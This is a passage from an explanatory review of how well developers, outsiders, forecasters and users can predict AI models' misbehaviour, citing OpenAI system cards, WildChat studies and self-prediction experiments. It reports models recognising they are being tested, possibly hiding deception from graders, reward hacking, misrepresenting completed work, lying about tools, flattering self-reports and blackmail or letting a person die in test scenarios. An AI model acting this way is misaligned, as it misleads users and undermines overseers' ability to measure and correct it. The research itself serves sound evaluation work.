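The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. More general reasoning about graders or monitors appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

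The advantage may be smaller for newer models doing agentic work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so the comparison with them is imperfect. OpenAI also found that reasoning about graders and monitors was almost equally common in real and simulated use.

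Astra still recognised the simulation far less often than it recognised some tests run by outsiders. In tests by Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

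### Replacing private conversations with WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. The collection contains many ordinary requests that a tester might not think of, but people who agree to publication may avoid sensitive subjects, and the conversations predate most work with AI agents.

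Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting forecasts of how often behaviours occur in ChatGPT differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a behaviour's real rate were 30 per 100,000, a typical forecast from WildChat would be too low at about 12 or too high at about 73, while one from private conversations would be about 17 or 53.

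Forecasts based on WildChat were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than chance, but someone using them to choose between two models would pick the worse one more than a third of the time.

For OpenAI's own models, an outsider might do better by assuming that the old rates still hold. Williams and colleagues' published figures imply that, for GPT-5.4, this assumption missed by an average factor of about 1.8 across the 20 behaviours. The 2.44 for WildChat covers three releases, so the comparison is only rough. WildChat is more useful when a developer has published no rates or when a behaviour has changed a lot. It can also reveal faults that a new model introduces, since GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to its real rate.

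In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 2 or 50 per 100,000.

The forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, with raw errors about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain two user messages or fewer, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Such conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

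Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. Some misbehaviour is hard to identify without it, because the grader needs to know how the model reasoned before answering. When Williams and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the test covered fewer than ten behaviours and could easily have missed a real effect. In the analysis of five models, the error rose on average only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

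An outsider would probably get worse results than these. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the safety systems OpenAI uses in its real service, and graded the replies with the company's own grading instructions. An outsider who reaches a model through its public programming interface may get different system instructions, tools and filters, and may have to write new grading instructions. The outsider would also need early access to the model to make the forecast before release.

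Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies, which cannot share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these 11 models.

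Sheahan and Carroll give two possible reasons why the rankings agree. WildChat may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations, or both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, also an OpenAI model, produced almost the same ranking, but a judge from another company would be a better check for favouritism.

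### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A simulation can find only the failures that occur in its sample. If a failure happens at random in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. For the 100,000 conversations in the WildChat study, the chance is about 1%. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations, far more than WildChat contains. Yet a service that handles 50 million conversations a day would produce about five such failures daily.

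An outsider who finds no instance of a behaviour in 100,000 replies can't rule it out. Its real rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, because a behaviour that common has a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

Forecasts are also imprecise for behaviours that do appear. Extremist content had a real rate of 4.6 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4. Even if WildChat matched real use perfectly, a sample of 100,000 could contain anywhere from 1 to 9 cases by chance alone. OpenAI does not expect its own, larger simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

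Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 90% of those one-in-10-million failures occur in the 1% of conversations that involve a certain kind of request. The failure rate within that group is about one in 111,000, so a sample of 1 million conversations from it should contain about nine failures. The researchers would then multiply the group's rate by 1% to estimate its contribution to the overall rate. This makes rare failures measurable, but the researchers have to know which kinds of conversation are likely to contain them and have enough of those conversations to sample. The method would still miss a catastrophic failure that depends on an unforeseen situation, or on a tool that did not exist when the conversations took place.

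### Making a forecast without being able to verify it

Once a model is public, an outsider can have it answer WildChat conversations, count the bad replies and publish a forecast of its misbehaviour rate in real use. Checking the forecast requires a representative sample of the model's real conversations, which only the company has. Running WildChat again would just measure the model's behaviour on the same conversations.

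Sheahan and Carroll could measure the error in the WildChat forecasts only because they had OpenAI's real rates. They had no such figures for other companies' models, so nobody outside those companies knows whether WildChat forecasts those models' behaviour equally well. Williams and colleagues suspect WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models, because the original conversations came from ChatGPT.

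Outsiders could check their forecasts only if the developer published the real rate of each behaviour, the number of conversations it sampled, the dates they came from and the kinds of use it left out. The developer would also have to share its grading instructions, or grade its private conversations with the outsiders' instructions, so that the same grader produced both the forecast and the real rate.

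OpenAI's own reports show how easily this kind of check can lapse. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly validate the April forecasts because it had changed its simulation too much, and promised to prioritise such checks in future.

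The forecast harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, about a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. But a direct comparison of the two models in simulation found no significant change in harassment, so most of the drop probably came from changes in the method or in the sampled conversations. A reader who compared the two reports without knowing this could easily have credited the new model with a large improvement.

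The model-safety section of September's GPT-6 Astra report contained neither a forecast for ChatGPT conversations nor a check of the July forecast. OpenAI did publish the simulation of internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Outsiders cannot repeat that simulation because it uses OpenAI employees' private code and requests.

Published rates would not expose every forecasting error, because the forecast and the check use the same grader. If a model learned to hide deception from that grader, the forecast and the count used to check it would both be too low, and they might agree closely. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, so this risk is growing. Detecting this kind of error would take another grader that works differently, or people reading a sample of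 the conversations.

All the evidence on the method's accuracy comes from people who work for the developer. Sheahan and Carroll are also among the original study's main authors, so the WildChat results do not independently confirm it. OpenAI's researchers chose the behaviours, the grader and the conversations to exclude, and the company benefits if regulators come to trust its forecasts. In their favour, the researchers registered their tests publicly, reported that the main one had failed and disclosed that one forecast was off by a factor of 21. No outside group appears to have replicated either study as of early December 2026.

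An outside team could do a partial replication now by running GPT-5.4 on WildChat with its own grader and comparing the results with the real rates that Williams and colleagues published. This would show how much accuracy an outsider loses by working without OpenAI's software and grading instructions, although the forecast would not be blind and the team would have to trust OpenAI's figures.

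## Predicting a model without testing it

Anyone forecasting from WildChat still has to run the model. Most outsiders cannot do that before release, and nobody can do it before the model is built. An analyst can instead work from records, such as the model's results on other tests or other models' results on the same test. A forecaster looking further ahead can use only the past pace of progress.

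### Comparing ways to predict behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, compares 15 methods of predicting a model's results on nine evaluations. Several of the methods never query the model. The evaluations cover exam knowledge and eight kinds of behavior, including discrimination, lying under pressure and blackmail. The paper tests 12 model configurations, made up of six smaller models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of the last three run both with and without reasoning.

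In the evaluation of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), a model answers exam questions in one subject. A user then insists that a different option is right, and the model's sycophancy rate is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. The predictor estimates this rate for each subject, for example 10% in law and 40% in chemistry. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the estimates with the measured rates, and a predictor who gives the same rate for every subject scores zero.

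They tuned each method on some subjects and scored it once on held-out subjects. Before the final scoring, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, of which nine held, one held in part and three failed. The table shows the average correlations on the held-out data.

| Who or what makes the prediction | Information used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
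| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | Their measured rates in the same conditions | 0.53 |

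### Asking the model

A model's description of itself is almost useless for predicting its behaviour. Models often deny a behaviour outright. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would give way to the user 0% of the time in every subject. Showing a model the exact questions raises the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to 0.24, but asking it about AI agents in general works just as well. Its answers also fit other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Models seem to have learned how AI assistants usually behave, and they describe that when asked about themselves.

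In the agent tests, the model was given only the opening of a long interaction, so its predictions may have been poor partly because the rest was hard to foresee. That explanation does not apply to the five single-turn tests, where the model was given everything that defined the situation.

Asking a model about "you" rather than a generic agent makes its answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points below the one they predicted for a generic agent in the same situation. In a test of whether models would use a forbidden tool under pressure, their self-reports were 42 points below the measured rates. Describing the misbehaviour more plainly can make this bias worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% for reward hacking, which means picking an answer it believes is wrong because it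 earns more points. When the question explained what was being measured, its prediction fell to 0%. An evaluator who can only ask questions should therefore ask about AI agents in general, which is equally accurate and less biased.

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that larger models give more accurate self-reports. Self-reports from the three leading models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

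When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own answers, all four got better at predicting how they would answer new categories of question. But the training also changed the answers, most of all in Llama 3.3, so part of what that model learned described how it answered before the training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of test.

### Reading the record

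The outside analyst was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. It read a model's measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest. It scored 0.28, while the model itself scored 0.19 from the same record. Claude Sonnet 4 could simply be better at reading such records. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read their own record and those of the other five. The models predicted no better from their own records (0.24) than from the others' (0.25).

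An outsider with a good set of a model's past results can therefore predict the model's behavior at least as well as the model itself can. A model's reputation is a poor substitute for those results. When the analyst had only a model's name and no records, it made similar predictions for all six models, and they fitted the named model no better than the others.

The average behaviour of other models predicted the target model's behaviour much better than the analyst did, but it was based on better information. It used other models' results in the conditions to be predicted, while the analyst saw only how the target model behaved in other conditions. An outsider who can choose what to collect should therefore usually look first for other models' results in the situation of interest. Adding the target model's testimony to the average did not improve the predictions. During development, the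 best combination scored 0.56, compared with 0.61 for the average alone.

The average of other models also predicted better than a method that does run the target model. Blandfort and Pawar had an AI system write new scenarios from a description of each test, then measured how the target model behaved in them. The correlation with the real results was only 0.14 overall. The exception was the test of blackmail, leaking and letting someone die, where this method reached 0.56 and the average of other models reached only 0.30. When the AI system could see the original test, the correlation fell to 0.27, because it copied the email inbox format but seldom recreated the pressure. Models behaved well in nearly every imitation of the lethal scenario, although some had let the person die in up to 85% of runs of the real test. An evaluator with access to a model can therefore learn very little if the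 tests are badly designed.

### Where the average of other models fails

The average can capture only what models have in common. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to one model with the formula

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates. The noise ceiling, c, is the correlation that a perfect predictor would get, which is below 1 because each measured rate comes from a limited number of runs. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.8, the share of reliable variation that the other models' behaviour leaves unexplained would be 44%.

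| Behaviour | Share specific to one model | Correlation, average of other models | Correlation, analyst with the model's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Reward hacking in an exam | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Handing a customer over to human staff | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Discriminating between applicants | 0.76 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
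| Breaking an airline's policy | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

Models do poorly on the same exam subjects, so their average score in each subject predicts a new model's strengths and weaknesses well. Models also seem to share patterns of reward hacking, but the test for it uses questions from the same subjects. Some of the agreement may therefore come from similar abilities in those subjects rather than a similar tendency to cheat.

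On the airline policy test, averaging other models' results did not help at all in predicting which requests would make a new model give in. The model works as a customer service agent with about 1,300 words of rules, and a simulated customer keeps pressing for a change the rules forbid. The booking system does not block the change, so whether the customer gets it depends on the model.

The exact figure of −0.09 deserves little weight, because it comes from only seven tasks per model with eight runs of each. The same method had scored 0.32 on the tasks used for development. But Blandfort and Pawar found that the policy test ranked near the top for model-specific behaviour in both sets of tasks, and no method predicted it well, with the best scoring 0.24. The shares also depend on which dozen models are compared.

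### What an outsider without access can predict

Suppose an airline wants to judge an unreleased model and can get published results for ten others. The airline could use their average to estimate reasonably well which subjects the new model will know least about and where it is most likely to lie under pressure (0.73). But the airline would learn very little from it about whether the model will refuse a forbidden refund, which is probably what the airline most wants to know. Someone has to test the model itself on the airline's own rules to find that out.

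The method's reliability also varies by model. Its correlation was 0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on, but only 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning off. The set of usable tests differed slightly between models, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who has never tested a model has no obvious way to know whether it is typical.

The predicted rates can be inaccurate even when the correlation is good. Estimates based on the average missed the measured rate by a mean of 18 percentage points, though they were about as likely to be too high as too low. That may be accurate enough for deciding what to test first, but it is far too imprecise for the misbehaviour in OpenAI's traffic, which occurs in a few dozen of every 100,000 replies.

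GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were left out of the scoring because they took no harmful action in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, each run 20 times, which left no variation to predict. They may be safe in such situations, or they may have recognised the tests, and Blandfort and Pawar could not tell which. Either way, the outsider is only predicting how a model will behave in tests, while an ordinary user sees at least some of its answers outside them. Predictors trained to read a model's reasoning might do better, but somebody has to run the model to produce that reasoning.

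### Forecasting models that nobody has built

People who forecast how future models will perform have no results from those models to consult. The most closely studied of these forecasters are superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the term originally referred to the most accurate 2% of participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

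In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
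|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Rapid improvement in language models caused all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate mistakes. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply sceptical of new technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The superforecasters' good record on other subjects evidently did not keep them from underestimating AI.

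Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. The result therefore does not show that extending the trend would have been more accurate than the forecasters on the AI questions alone.

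The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, and the underestimates have continued. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 and 2030 forecasts were only a few solutions apart, and a small gain could quickly make the experts look very wrong.

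METR, a testing organisation, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In a spring 2026 survey with a baseline of 1.5 hours, the median expert expected this to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster about 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

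### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of those leaders' warnings.

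Todd, who was also on the panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast lower scores. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% Todd had expected for 2030.

Forecasts about unsolved problems were less accurate. In December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. The median expert on the institute's panel later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

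Todd gives two reasons for the mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and a model that has just doubled a tiny score may soon do very well.

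The comparison is informal, and its timing favours Todd's conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as a model passes it, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may yet prove too optimistic. The timing can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make the overall record look more one-sided than it is.

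Some forecasters did much better. In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath and a result of 40.7%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, though OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% soon afterwards. The group was also close on a benchmark of machine-learning research. Its forecasts were too low for hacking (62% forecast, 82% actual) and computer use (60%, 72.6%), and too high for fixing software bugs (88%, 80.9%).

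This group followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. People who always expect fast progress will look skilful in a year when progress is fast, but optimism alone does not seem to explain the result, because members who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They later revised that figure to about 75%. An outsider who wants a second opinion could use forecasting bots instead of hiring experts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between a team of the ten best forecasting bots and ten professionals.

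### Why conduct is harder to forecast than benchmark scores

Misbehaviour rates are harder to forecast than benchmark scores. Benchmark forecasters usually predict the best score that any model will reach, which can't fall and which many companies are working to raise. They can also extrapolate from published past scores. A misbehaviour rate belongs to a single model and can rise or fall from one model to the next. For example, GPT-5.4 lied about tools more often than GPT-5.2 but helped with violent wrongdoing less often. A developer that notices a high rate may also reduce it through further training before release, which would make even a well-founded forecast wrong.

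Training tends to improve the same skills in all models, so a forecaster can predict that the next one will be better at maths. The airline results also suggest that whether a model follows a rule when a customer objects depends much more on the particular model. To predict that, a forecaster would need to know how its developer plans to train it, which outsiders rarely do. Some behaviours are common to many models, as lying under pressure seems to be, so some will be easier to predict than others.

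Questions about a model's conduct are also harder to settle. The 2025 survey came closest to one when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, which required forecasters to predict the company's decisions as well as the models' abilities. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, although forecasters had given that only a 30% chance. The question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

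Even those ratings mostly describe what a model could help someone do. A forecaster could correctly predict that the next model will be able to break into a computer network without knowing how often it will do so without being asked. To test predictions of that rate, an organiser would need the developer to agree in advance to publish it, whatever it turned out to be.

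## What users can predict and report

Users have an advantage over most forecasters because they can run the model. Whenever they give it a new kind of task, they are predicting, often without thinking about it, that it will do the task well enough. Each user has seen only a few of the model's answers, so the prediction depends on how they generalize from those answers.

### Generalising from one answer

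After seeing a model's answer to one question, a person can judge how likely the model is to get a different question right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) represent this judgement as a probability, given by what they call the human generalisation function.

Researchers asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 test tasks.

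Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and used it to choose later questions. BERT scored a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81), compared with 50% for guessing, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that failures affect people's beliefs more than successes do.

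A model can do at least as well as another on every question and still serve its user worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who correctly works out the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. After watching the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the same user may trust it with all three subjects. If the user's questions are split equally among them, a third of the answers will be wrong.

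How far to trust a model depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs α points, using the model pays when the probability of a right answer is above

α / (1 + α)

When a mistake and a right answer matter equally (α = 1), the threshold is 50%. When a mistake matters 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models at several thresholds by how well people's expectations matched the models' results, with mistakes weighted by α. The table shows three of them.

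| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, and they doubted GPT-4's wrong answers slightly less than Alpaca's. When people see a model get hard questions right, they also trust it more on questions it gets wrong. For example, people who saw Llama-2 correctly track the players' positions in a football puzzle became more confident that it would solve an almost identical one, which it got wrong.

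The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and relies on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs instead of their actual beliefs. The score also adjusts for how often each model was wrong, so it measures how well people foresee a model's errors, not how many errors they encounter. GPT-4's users could have been better off overall because it made fewer mistakes. Still, the result suggests that people don't get better at foreseeing the remaining errors as models improve.

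### Guessing what a model will choose

Those questions had right answers, but He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied choices that depend on a person's preferences. In January 2025 they had 300 Americans make nine decisions about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money and playing simple games. The participants then predicted the average choice GPT-4o made on behalf of a human user. They saw the exact instructions GPT-4o had received and earned a bonus for each guess within 10%.

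| Decision | People's own average | People's guess for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average guess was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. In eight, the guess was only 8% to 20% of the way from the human average to the model's. In the ninth, the bet in the table, the guess was further from the model's average than the human average was.

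People also projected their own preferences onto the model, so someone who gave away more tokens expected GPT-4o to give away more. Participants with more experience using AI tools were no more accurate. He and colleagues also had 300 other people predict human choices. This group projected their preferences about as strongly but predicted much more accurately. Assuming that others are like oneself works reasonably well for predicting people.

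He and colleagues used a mathematical model of delegation to show that this habit can leave users worse off when an AI improves. Suppose a user working without help typically ends up 10 units from the best choice and notices only a fifth of the AI's bias. An AI that is 60 units off seems to be 12 off, so the user does not delegate. An improved AI that is 40 off seems to be only 8 off, so the user delegates and ends up 40 units from the best choice.

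GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, and newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think people will still project their own tastes, because users with different preferences will make different guesses about the same answer.

### Whether explanations help

A model usually gives reasons for its answer, and users might be able to use those reasons to judge whether to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared users' confidence in an answer with the probability the model assigned to it, which users normally can't see. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance each answer was right.

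The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the standard explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, their mistakes came mostly from trusting the model too much. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure of. Everyday users probably see fewer errors, but they may be no better at recognising them.

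Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People did better when the wording matched the model's internal probability, expressing doubt when that probability was low. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting the matching cases from an experiment they had already run. Developers are better placed than users to match the wording to the probability, since they control how a model expresses doubt.

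Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its next answer. Each of the 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The study used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups written in different ways.

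When participants were given explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could well be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, though some of it may come from participants having already done the task once.

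Explanations helped most when the follow-up added a relevant fact to the question, raising accuracy from 76% to 82%. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, people got 36% right without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The volunteers' notes suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up, and badly when it included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up. For example, one volunteer read that delivering mail is less dangerous than certain other jobs and wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

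Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI judges, which gained far more from explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Studies that use AI predictors, as most of the recent work does, may therefore be weak evidence about human users.

The findings in that work also conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help five AI predictors anticipate their behaviour, mainly in decisions based on tables of data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and odd behaviour in response to open-ended requests, and found that explanations from two Qwen models helped none of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves did not reliably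 fix this, because the trained models made confident and often wrong statements about what would have changed their answer. People mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions, so the negative result is probably closer to everyday use.

### Learning from a tool's mistakes

Users can also learn by watching a model fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, and planted errors in one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

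The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the same error rate to continue, and did not mind risk, would have bid up to $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. People lowered their bids by 6 cents between one error and five, when a 20-cent cut would have matched the change in the error rate. They also had to write the tool's instructions. Doubts about their own skill might explain why their bids were low, but not why the bids changed so little as errors increased.

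Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because failing at something easy makes a tool seem unpredictable. But the bids in the two cases were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The experiments with human predictors used GPT-4o, older models or a tool with planted errors. I expect people to find the errors of today's models harder to predict because they see fewer errors to learn from, but these experiments cannot show whether this is true.

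### From complaints to a fix

Individual users are poor at predicting how a model will behave, but millions of them together try far more things than any team of testers could. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users began complaining online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Others noticed it had become worse at quantitative work, and some posted the worst replies they could provoke. By 29 April, OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

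*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show what users' reports can do and how much luck was involved. No single report led to the fix. Likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count, which showed OpenAI that many kinds of users had met the same problem. It was lucky that the model's replies were often funny or shocking, which helped them spread, and that OpenAI could fix the problem by restoring the previous version.

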